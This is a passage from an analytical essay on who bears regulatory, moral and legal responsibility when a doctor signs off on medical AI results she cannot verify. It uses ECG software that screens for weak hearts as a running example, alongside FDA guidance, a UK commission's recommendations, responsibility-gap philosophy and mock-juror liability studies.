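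The FDA issued revised guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The most relevant change, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the agency used to treat urgency as a reason software failed the third criterion and now considers it mainly under the fourth. Its position is that a professional making a time-critical decision may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation.

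A doctor with ten seconds to act may be no more able to check a recommendation than one who is shown no basis for it, even if the software displays three pages of reasons. National Law Review says the FDA will consider how automated the software is as well as whether the decision is time-critical. However, the agency has not defined "time-critical", and National Law Review warns that the word could describe many situations in health care. A hospital can also create time pressure that the developer never intended, by giving a doctor 200 recommendations to approve in an afternoon.

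According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. But a manufacturer of a complete black box could supply all of this too, and none of it concerns the particular patient. If the FDA accepted such a description as the "basis", the criterion would be much weaker. It makes more sense to require the facts and reasoning behind the individual recommendation as well.

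The revised guidance also relaxes the requirement that software offer a list of options. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce its device rules against certain software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. Requiring a list would have been a weak safeguard anyway, given how badly radiologists did with one in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

A larger weakness is that software that meets the criterion escapes FDA regulation as a device, which leaves the professional to do much of the checking that the agency would otherwise do. Yet doctors who can review the basis of an answer often miss its errors, as many physicians did when CORA seemed to cite support for a wrong answer. A language model that produces a fluent but inaccurate rationale might appear to meet the criterion while making its mistakes harder to notice.

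Software that fails the criterion can still be lawful, but its developer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective enough for its intended use. That is a sensible requirement when the reviewer cannot check the software's output. Once the FDA has authorised the product, though, the exemption's test of independent review no longer matters.

### What the UK's commission recommends

The UK's approach starts with how responsibility is divided. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission to advise on the rules for AI. This body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, a hospital doctor, and his deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner.

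MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 people contributed to the commission, and that public support for AI depended on strong safety standards, openness about its use and meaningful human oversight. The charity Patient Safety Learning summarises responses to the commission's call for evidence. Patients and the public expected a human clinician to check and validate decisions involving AI, health professionals warned about over-reliance on its output, and industry supported having a human in the loop.

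The Health Foundation, a British charity, also held workshops with 78 members of the public, who made accuracy their top priority and human oversight a critical condition. The two go together for most AI, but they can conflict when the reviewer cannot check the output, because her overrides make an accurate system less accurate.

ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, warns that a human in the loop can become a superficial form of governance, in which a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already settled. It recommends protecting the points where people exercise judgement, including through limits on what AI may do. That would help a doctor who has a judgement to exercise. For the ECG flag, the commission's foreword offers a more useful thought, that people should do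 what people are good at and leave to AI what AI is good at. The general practitioner is good at learning whether her patient is breathless and whether he wants treatment.

The commission proposes that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission's concern that frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after deployment. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* summarises Recommendation 28, which is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should clearly allocate responsibilities, including who delivers the necessary risk controls. For the ECG software, such a contract could require the practice to arrange an echocardiogram for every flagged patient, and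 Anumana to collect the results and warn practices if accuracy falls.

The commission also recommends training for staff and guidance on whether an organisation is ready to use AI. For the ECG software, a readiness check would help more than training, because it could show before purchase whether a practice has access to heart scans.

*Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the trade association techUK, reports a broader principle, that people should answer only for what they are able to understand, to control and to do something about. A lawyer could read this too narrowly to help the general practitioner, because she understands what a flag means, controls whether it takes effect and can act on it, but can't tell whether it is right. According to Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, the commission said that professionals should not be accountable for risks they "cannot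 realistically manage". This version fits her better. Medical Protection also welcomes the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong. But it criticises the report for making no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, so the report's words on responsibility would not by themselves protect a doctor in court.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). This did not immediately change the law (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). A working group of health bodies and regulators, including NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, will clarify who is responsible for what. The MHRA has promised a detailed plan by spring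 2027.

By then it also intends to consult on how to classify AI devices, and on considering their design and context of use when assessing their intended purpose. This could matter a good deal to a blind validator, because a regulator that considered context could treat the ECG software differently in a cardiology department and in a practice without an ultrasound machine, instead of accepting the same sentence about clinical judgement for both.

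The UK already has one relevant rule in force, separate from the commission's work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 so that a decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics such as health. A decision that a doctor merely signs is therefore even more clearly solely automated under the UK wording than under the EU's. The Act keeps stricter limits on automated decisions that use health data.

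### Restrict the decision, regulate the product or reassign the duties

| Approach | Consequence when the reviewer is blind | Effect on the ECG software |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The hospital needs explicit consent or an authorising law, and must provide safeguards | Probably restricts using "not detected" alone to cancel a scan |
| US independent-review criterion | The software loses its exemption and the FDA regulates it | None, because software that analyses a heart signal is a device anyway |
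| UK commission | Manufacturers and healthcare providers take on more of the duties | Could make a contract specify who arranges scans and monitors errors |

The three approaches apply at different times, so a country could combine them. The American criterion determines whether the FDA must examine the software before it goes on sale, while the UK's contracts would apply when a practice buys and uses it. Article 22 protects the individual patient when the practice acts on a result.

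The rules also give organisations different reasons to keep a reviewer who only signs. Under Article 22, a hospital may hope that the reviewer's signature will make an automated decision look human. In the US, a developer can avoid device regulation by displaying reasons that a doctor could review, even if few doctors have time to do so. The UK's model of shared responsibility gives organisations less reason to keep such a reviewer, since a signature would not relieve the manufacturer or the practice of its own duties. However, a contract that makes everyone responsible for safety may fail to assign specific tasks, such as booking a scan.

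In the earlier example, a practice would cancel scans for 1,000 breathless patients with "not detected" results, about 16 of whom have weak hearts. The FDA's review would establish how often such results are wrong, but not whether the practice should rely on them to cancel scans. Article 22 might require the practice to ask each patient for explicit consent, but if all 1,000 agreed, the 16 would still go without a scan. A contract that forbade the practice to cancel a scan on the software's result alone would protect them, if someone checked that the practice obeyed it.

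## Can someone who cannot check an output be morally responsible for it?

A contract or statute can make a doctor answer for an AI's mistake whether or not she deserves blame. On most philosophical accounts, she deserves blame only if she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies these two conditions to medicine and adds that someone who lacked knowledge or control escapes responsibility only if the lack was not her own fault. A doctor who never opened the software's instructions can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know that most of its flags are false.

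Suppose the general practitioner approves "Low LVEF Not Detected" for a man whose tracing looks normal but whose heart is weak. She could have rejected the result or sent him for a scan anyway, so she controlled the approval, but not how the software classified his tracing. She knew, or could have known, that about one in 64 such results was wrong in Anumana's study, but she had no way in her practice to tell that his was one of them.

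### Responsible for what?

People who call the doctor responsible may mean that she is responsible for the output, for her decision to rely on it, or for answering to the patient afterwards. The accuracy of the output can easily differ from the quality of her decision. If she sends a man the software flagged for an echocardiogram and his heart is healthy, the software was wrong, but she was right to act on the flag. If she starts another man on heart drugs because of a flag alone and a scan later confirms it, the software was right, but she still should not have taken the risk, because about 70% of the flags in the study were false.

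The general practitioner can be answerable to her patient without having caused the harm. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for a task, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. The general practitioner is not the author of the software's error, but she has a duty of care towards the man with the weak heart and can tell him why she acted as she did.

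### A gap where someone should be responsible

A responsibility gap arises when it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. The term comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and a person who operates it as specified takes over both control and responsibility. If someone's candle burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machines will do.

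One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for places with no experienced pathologist. In a footnote he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects the idea because those places have no such expert. A hospital that uses a blind validator keeps the person in that proposal but drops the verification.

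The argument is weaker for software that does not learn in use. Its manufacturer can test each version before release and predict roughly how often it will be wrong, though not for which patients. Someone also decides how readily it flags a patient, and a more sensitive setting would miss fewer patients with weak hearts but raise more false flags. The people who chose the setting and those who decided to use the software in a practice without a scanner can be asked to defend their decisions.

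There may still be nobody to blame for a particular missed heart condition. Some philosophers conclude that such a case leaves no responsibility gap. They argue that a wrong diagnosis within an accepted error rate involves no wrongdoing, just as a factory may be allowed to sell goods of which 2.5% are defective. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes meeting the accepted standard is morally enough. A standard can indeed be too lax, but that makes the people who set or accepted it responsible and gives no reason to blame the doctor who happened to sign off on the diagnosis. Matthias himself allows that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that society then shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

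### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In practice, people may blame the wrong person rather than nobody. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident much worse, but the designers had given them misleading information,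 and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was causing trouble.

A missed weak heart would leave a similar record. The patient's notes would show a normal-looking tracing, a "not detected" result and the general practitioner's signature, but not who bought the software or who decided that the practice could manage without a scanner. The general practitioner has a stronger case for being excused than the operators, because they actively made things worse, while she could have helped the man only by ordering a scan she had no particular reason to order.

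Many people already expect the doctor to take the blame. In British interviews for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), most participants thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patients' outcomes, though one doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers. Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said that they remained accountable even for systems they did not fully control, and patients wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker. The prostate study notes that the way it asked about responsibility may have influenced this result. These findings suggest that few people would look beyond the doctor who signed for someone to blame, but they can't show that blaming her is fair.

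### Disagreeing with something that gives no reasons

Doctors often ask a colleague for a second opinion. If the two disagree, each has reason to be less confident, because the other is a peer with similar training who has seen the same evidence. They can settle the matter by comparing reasons. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a doctor cannot disagree with an AI in this sense. The AI gives no reasons she could challenge, and it does not respond to hers. She must justify the decision alone, whether she accepts a diagnosis she cannot confirm or rejects it without being able to say what is wrong with it.

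Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A doctor consults a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before they can discuss it. They think the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This seems to confuse responsibility for the diagnosis with its reliability. The colleague's death leaves the doctor with nobody to question or share the blame, but it doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be right. If she could get no other opinion, ignoring the diagnosis would be reckless.

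One proposed solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor need do nothing more if the AI confirms her diagnosis but must ask another physician if it contradicts her. This works when the second physician can see relevant evidence, such as a visible lump. It would work badly for the ECG software, because two general practitioners would look at the same normal-looking tracing and agree that the heart seemed fine. If their agreement settled the matter, the practice would dismiss true flags on such tracings along with false ones, and could cite the two doctors' agreement as justification. The second opinion has to come from someone with an echocardiography machine.

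The rule also requires too little of her when the AI agrees with her. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, since two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. But if every case therefore needed another physician, the AI would save no time, which they say may be a reason to reject the rule. With the ECG software, for example, a "not detected" result and a normal-looking tracing seem to confirm each other, but a tracing can look normal when the heart is weak, so the general practitioner's agreement adds little to the software's own record. Yet clinicians can easily find such a confirmation persuasive. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept a mistaken confirmation from an AI in 5% to 30% of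 decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

Kempt and Nagel show that the doctor cannot share the burden of justification with the software, but that doesn't mean she cannot meet it. She can justify sending a man the software has flagged for a scan by pointing to the software's track record.

### Ignorance that is someone's fault

Ignorance does not excuse someone who deliberately avoided knowing. The philosopher Holly Smith called an act that culpably worsens one's own knowledge a "benighting act", and Lang and colleagues ask whether using a black-box AI is one. They say every option leaves a doctor ignorant of something. If she uses the AI, she loses insight into the basis of a diagnosis, and if she doesn't, her judgment is still subject to human error and bias. They conclude that clinicians and hospitals are not responsible for what the AI outputs but are responsible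 for choosing to rely on a system whose workings they cannot see.

If every option leaves a general practitioner ignorant of something, her ignorance alone can't show that she chose badly by using software she cannot check. Whether she chose badly depends on whether she could have known more about the patient. The software's flag only adds to what she would know from a normal-looking tracing, so she has lost nothing by using it.

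A clinician is in a different position if she cancels a breathless patient's echocardiogram because the software returned "not detected". The scan would have shown whether his heart was weak. Cancelling it is what Smith calls a benighting act, a choice that causes a person's later ignorance. If his heart is weak, her ignorance does not excuse her for missing it.

The main example in Lang and colleagues' paper is closer to this second case than they allow. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He defers to the AI and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Lang and colleagues ask what more anyone could expect of a doctor who knew the AI was more accurate, but one could expect him to recommend the biopsy. With the accuracy rates in the earlier example, 95% for the AI and 85% for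 the doctor, the doctor would be right in about 23% of their disagreements. On those figures, it is unreasonable to skip the test that would settle the diagnosis, even though he can reasonably defer to the AI about which diagnosis is more likely.

A person or organization can also be responsible because of an earlier choice, as when a practice buys the software without asking how its patients will get scans. Lang and colleagues report Ezio Di Nucci's view that whoever delegates a task to an AI remains responsible for the result. On this view, a hospital that lets software allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery is as responsible as if its staff had thrown darts at a weighted board. The view applies to the partners who decided that the ECG software would sort their patients, but not to a salaried doctor who joined the practice a year later, when the software was already running.

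### Relying on people one cannot check

A general practitioner acts every day on blood results from a laboratory she has never visited. If a machine there gives a wrong but plausible potassium reading, few people would blame her for believing it. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, apply a "principle of confidence" to such cases. A participant in a joint activity, such as driving in traffic or operating in a surgical team, may assume that the others are doing their duty and need not keep checking, unless there are clear and concrete signs that someone is not. In that case, the participant has a duty to step in.

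Fair reliance would be the rule for a doctor using AI. She would have a duty to contradict the output only in particular circumstances, such as when someone is using the system outside its authorised purpose or when she has concrete and serious doubts about its reliability. One claimed advantage is that the burden of proof would not automatically shift to the clinician.

The general practitioner will rarely see a sign that an output may be wrong. Two examples are a "not detected" result for a patient with swollen ankles and a tracing with another patient's name on it. A run of false flags is harder to interpret. If she hears that five flagged patients in a row had healthy hearts, she may suspect a fault, but because 30.5% of flags are correct, this would happen by chance about one time in six.

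Verdicchio and Perin admit that the principle fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that a system is normally reliable, which may be premature for some, and it was made for people who have duties of their own. They also say that a doctor must understand how and why the system reached its decision. The general practitioner doesn't understand this about the ECG software, so that requirement would rule out her using it. They defend treating AI differently from ordinary medicine by saying that when a doctor lacks knowledge in ordinary medicine, someone else usually has it, while nobody can get a useful causal explanation from a black box. But London's examples of aspirin and lithium show that doctors may rely on something well tested that nobody can fully explain.

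The comparison with laboratories faces a better objection. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that medicine has long spread responsibility across teams, but point out that each member could in principle explain their contribution and others could question it. With an opaque AI, nobody can reconstruct what may have been the deciding factor. This matters most when a result looks wrong. A doctor who doubts a potassium result can ring the laboratory or send another sample. Running the same tracing through the same software again would give her no new information, and Anumana's engineers could explain how they tested the software but perhaps not why it flagged this man. She needs an echocardiogram to check the software's result, just as she would use a second blood sample to check the laboratory's. If her practice can arrange one, her reliance on the software is much more like her reliance on a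 laboratory.

### Taking responsibility on

People sometimes accept responsibility for things that were not their fault. For example, a shop manager might apologise for a delivery that the courier lost and send another. Lang and colleagues think doctors, hospitals and developers should accept responsibility for black boxes in a similar way. They draw on Maximilian Kiener, who argues that a person can take on responsibility that nobody else holds by declaring it, for instance by saying "it was my fault".

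They describe this as "forced supererogation", a term from Shlomo Cohen. Supererogation means going beyond one's duty, and declining to do so is ordinarily not wrong. In a forced case, taking responsibility would be especially praiseworthy, but declining would be wrong, although nobody could blame the person for it.

They argue that declining responsibility is wrong mainly because the people involved chose the technology knowing that it would leave gaps. The partners who bought the ECG software chose it, but the salaried doctor did not, so this reason does not apply to her. If her contract makes her sign every result, she is not voluntarily accepting responsibility by signing.

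A doctor can take on responsibility only for what she is able to do, even if she agrees to do more. A lifeguard who agrees to watch a pool from a windowless room is not responsible for spotting swimmers in trouble, because she can't see them. But she may well be at fault for agreeing, since parents will let their children swim believing someone is watching. A general practitioner who agrees to verify flags from normal-looking tracings is in much the same position. If she understood the job and could have turned it down, she shares responsibility for the false reassurance that someone is checking the flags, but not for each wrong flag.

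The general practitioner can still sincerely take responsibility for some things. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) holds that clinicians vouch, openly or by implication, for the tools they use and the trade-offs built into them. She can vouch that the software suits this patient and that its error rate is acceptable for deciding who gets a scan. She can also promise to explain what happened if the result proves wrong.

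### Sharing it out

Responsibility can be divided among several parties. Lang and colleagues distinguish four responsibility gaps and assign each to the people whose normal work is closest to it.

| Gap | Who should take it on, according to Lang and colleagues | What this could mean for the ECG software |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating errors and preventing harm | Developers and their companies | Anumana warns practices about patients whose weak hearts it often misses |
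| Explaining a result to the patient | Hospital and clinical staff | The doctor explains what the software is for and how often it is wrong |
| Answering for harm afterwards | Hospital and clinical staff | The practice apologises and helps the patient get treatment |
| Preventing the same error again | Developers and their companies | Anumana uses missed cases to improve the next version |

This division between developers and hospitals is a sensible start, but it is too simple. Anumana can anticipate which tracings its software will misread, but only the practice knows that its patients wait three months for an echocardiogram. Hospitals can also prevent an error from recurring even if they don't understand the model. Lang and colleagues describe how a New York hospital changed its procedures after it wrongly sent home a 12-year-old boy who then died of sepsis. They see the change partly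 as something the hospital owed to him and his family. A practice that missed a weak heart could likewise stop cancelling scans on the basis of "not detected" results.

Grouping "hospital and clinical staff" together also obscures which of them had a choice. A hospital can pay compensation and change its procedures. The doctor usually can do neither, but she is the one who will face the patient. Lang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist should tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty as a doctor. That apology fits because he could have ordered a biopsy. It would be misleading from the general practitioner who approved an output without being able to detect what it had missed. She could say that she is sorry it happened, that the software missed the patient's weak heart, that she had no way of knowing,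 and that she will find out what the practice can do for him.

Greater responsibility for the manufacturer does not always mean less for the doctor. If Anumana hid a fault and the doctor also ignored a patient's breathlessness, both did something wrong, and neither's wrongdoing excuses the other's.

### When the clinician had no say

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the AI Act leaves the clinician accountable for results without matching control over what determines them. The Act places less of a burden on her than this suggests, since its oversight duties fall on the provider and the deployer. But once a hospital has named her as the overseer, patients and colleagues are likely to expect her to answer for the results anyway.

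Some argue that a clinician who cannot decline an AI's recommendation cannot sensibly be held accountable for what follows from it. This is right, but it does not cover a general practitioner who can decline any recommendation but not the software or the job of approving its results. Her freedom to accept or reject a flag meets the control condition for moral responsibility for that choice. It does not help her meet the knowledge condition, because she still cannot check whether the flag is correct.

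*Beyond Automation* offers a useful test, which it calls professional exigibility, based on what one could reasonably demand of a competent professional in the actual circumstances. In its example, two clinicians have access to the same validated AI. One gets training, information and support from her hospital, while the other has the system in name only, with too little training or support. Conduct that can fairly be demanded of the first clinician may be unfair to demand of the second. The paper adds that a hospital's failings do not automatically free a clinician of her duties.

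A doctor who could have learned to use the software properly but didn't bother is responsible for her mistakes with it. If her hospital never offered the training, much of that responsibility moves to the hospital. But it would be unfair in any hospital to demand that she spot the software's false flags, because no training could teach her to do that.

A doctor who has no say over the software still has some responsibility for how its results are used. If the salaried doctor learns that her practice is cancelling breathless patients' scans because of "not detected" results, she knows enough to object, and she can warn the patients she sees. How much we can demand of her depends on how difficult it would be for her to object. A locum on a week's contract has less power than a partner to change the practice's rules, but either can easily tell a breathless patient that he still needs a scan.

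### What she can fairly be held to

In each of the following cases the software returns "not detected" and the patient's heart is weak.

| What happened | Is the general practitioner to blame? |
|---|---|
| The patient had no symptoms and nobody would have scanned him without the software | No |
| The patient was breathless, and she cancelled his scan because of the result | Yes, for giving up the test |
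| The practice's rules cancelled the scan, and nobody told her | No, but whoever made the rule is |
| The practice's rules cancelled the scan, and she knew and said nothing | Partly, depending on what speaking up would have cost her |

In the first case, blaming her would mean blaming her for bad luck. If 64 doctors each approved one "not detected" result for a patient like those in Anumana's study, about one of them would have a patient with a weak heart. That doctor would have had the same information as the other 63 and made the same decision.

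The clinician can fairly be held responsible for knowing the software's published error rates and limits, noticing a wrong name or an unsuitable patient, and asking about symptoms and what the patient wants. She should act on a flag only as far as its accuracy justifies, report the misses she hears about, and tell the practice that she cannot verify the results it asks her to approve. Nobody can fairly blame her for not knowing which results are wrong, or for failing to notice a decline in accuracy that would show up only across thousands of patients.

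The general practitioner owes the patient an honest account, even when she is not to blame. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals obligations that health professionals had before AI. Telling a patient what went wrong is one of the oldest. To do this honestly, the general practitioner must be able to say what her signature meant, so she should refuse, where she can, to sign a form that says "result verified" for an output she could not check.

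## Who is legally liable when an approved output is wrong?

A patient who sues his doctor over a wrong AI output will usually claim negligence. He must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the expected standard, and that the breach caused him harm. American and German courts both use this framework, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). English courts use a similar one. Doctors plainly owe their patients a duty of care, so most disputes concern breach and causation.

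### The standard of care

English law compares a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of her profession. Under the Bolam case of 1957, she is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Under the Bolitho case of 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one. Courts also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of a harm against the burden of preventing it (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

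No ordinary skilled general practitioner could see a weak heart in a normal-looking ECG, so failing to see one is not a breach of duty. A court would look instead at what the practitioner did with the software's result.

A careless clinician may still not be liable, because the patient must prove that proper care would more likely than not have prevented his harm. Suppose she approved 40 "Low LVEF Not Detected" results in five minutes without opening any of the tracings. That probably falls below the standard of care, but if the patient's tracing would have looked normal to her on careful review, her carelessness made no difference to him.

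### Four cases

The doctor can follow or override an output, and the output can prove right or wrong.

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Usually no harm and no claim | Depends on whether a responsible doctor would have relied on it for this patient |
| She overrides it | She may have to justify leaving a serious condition undiagnosed | Usually no harm and no claim |

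If she follows a correct flag, the patient has an echocardiogram, learns that his heart is weak and starts treatment. If she skipped the scan and prescribed a drug that injured him, she could face a claim even though the flag was correct. A court would ask whether a responsible doctor would have treated him on the flag alone.

If the clinician follows a wrong flag, the patient has a needless scan, which rarely does enough harm to be worth suing over. A wrong "not detected" result is more serious. If the patient felt well and his tracing looked normal, she probably isn't negligent, because few doctors without the software would have sent him for a scan. She probably is negligent if he was breathless and she cancelled his scan because of the result.

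Berz discusses a similar case, in which a doctor stops investigating because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has recommended the tool, relying on it is at first sight reasonable. But the doctor must still follow the tool's instructions and consider the patient's other symptoms and test results. When the consequences could be grave and she cannot tell why the software produced its output, she may have a duty to investigate further, which for the breathless patient means keeping the scan.

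A doctor who cannot check an output faces the greatest legal risk when she overrides one that is correct. Suppose the general practitioner rejects a flag because the patient feels well and his tracing looks normal, and he later develops heart failure. She could point out that about 70% of such flags are false, but that leaves a 30% chance of a serious condition that a painless scan would have found. Berz cites Marriott v West Midlands (1999) as an example of courts being willing to question a decision not to refer a patient even when the risk was small. The patient would still have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have helped him.

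If the clinician overrides a wrong flag, she spares the patient a scan, and if she overrides a wrong "not detected" result, she orders a scan that shows his weak heart. She may have been guessing, but negligence law does not compensate patients for bad decisions that did not harm them.

A doctor who cannot check an AI's flags has a legal reason to follow them all, because she could be sued over any correct flag she rejects. Following them all also suits patients, as long as a flag only leads to a scan.

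### Is it negligent to disagree with a more accurate machine?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (*Arizona Law Review*, 2019) that malpractice law could eventually push doctors out of diagnosis. They expect courts to treat the use of a machine as the standard of care once it is demonstrably better than doctors at a given diagnosis. A doctor who then overrides the machine would take "a terrible malpractice risk", because the patient's lawyer could show that the machine was more likely to be right. Hospitals would have legal and financial reasons to let the machine decide alone.

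They fear this would eventually make diagnosis worse. Fewer doctors would train in the specialty, and there would be fewer human diagnoses to train and check the next machines. If a machine consistently misread some set of symptoms and doctors acted on its diagnosis, the records might contain nothing to expose the mistake. They propose changing the standard of care to require a physician to participate meaningfully, even though this would cost more.

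Berz disagrees that greater accuracy alone creates a duty to use or follow a machine. A machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient, and it may be worse for a minority group. Berz argues that a duty to follow an output arises only if the use of the device is lawful and suits the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the device produced the output. Even then, the doctor may depart from the output if she can give a clinical reason.

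The first two conditions are sensible, but the third would give the wrong answer for the ECG flag. The general practitioner cannot learn why the software flagged her patient, so on Berz's account she would have no duty to follow the flag. Yet she knows that his chance of having a weak heart is about 30%, and that is enough to see that he should have a scan. Berz's condition works better when following the output means skipping a test or starting a risky treatment.

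Froomkin and colleagues' remedy, physician participation, has a similar difficulty. It can preserve skill and independent data when the physician can form her own diagnosis, as a radiologist can from a mammogram. Requiring a general practitioner to approve ECG flags would preserve neither, because she can't make the diagnosis from the ECG herself. Echocardiograms would add independent evidence to the records, especially if some patients with "not detected" results also had one.

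### How lay people judge doctors who use AI

Few court decisions exist to test these predictions. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and Berz relies largely on older rulings about other matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, and those that go to court take years.

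Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of what a doctor might face in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

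| Brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein calls the effect of disagreeing with a correct AI an "AI penalty". He suggests that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that AI makes mistakes. A lawyer defending the general practitioner would therefore want jurors to know that about one in 64 "not detected" results was wrong in Anumana's study. The lawyer would also need to explain that even a specialist could not have seen anything wrong with the tracing, because jurors used to cases like the brain bleed might assume that the general practitioner had overlooked something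 visible.

Penn State describes a second experiment by the same research group, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict real-world outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem.

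A second reading may help a radiologist find a bleed, but it would not help a general practitioner reading a normal tracing. Its only benefit to her might be to make her look more careful in court. A practice that adopted double readings for this reason would use doctors' time for legal protection without making any patient safer.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested how people judge doctors who accept AI advice as well as those who reject it. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had either accepted the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers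 included physicians because German courts routinely appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides whether a doctor breached the standard of care.

| Advice and response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
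| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. The American results matched those of a 2021 experiment with the same story, so the pattern seems fairly stable. But the differences are modest, every average is on the favourable side of the scale, and results from one story about chemotherapy may not apply to other decisions.

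If the pattern carries over to the ECG software, a doctor who accepts "not detected" for a patient without symptoms should be fairly safe from liability, since the result agrees with ordinary care. A doctor who cancels a breathless patient's scan because of the same result is departing from ordinary care on the software's advice. Lay people might excuse her, since in the ratings they judged accepting non-standard advice about as reasonable as rejecting it. A court should be less forgiving, because she cancelled a test that could have shown whether the software was right.

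Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. Radiologists who recognise a false alarm might still order a test they believe is pointless, because a jury would hold them liable if the AI turned out to be right.

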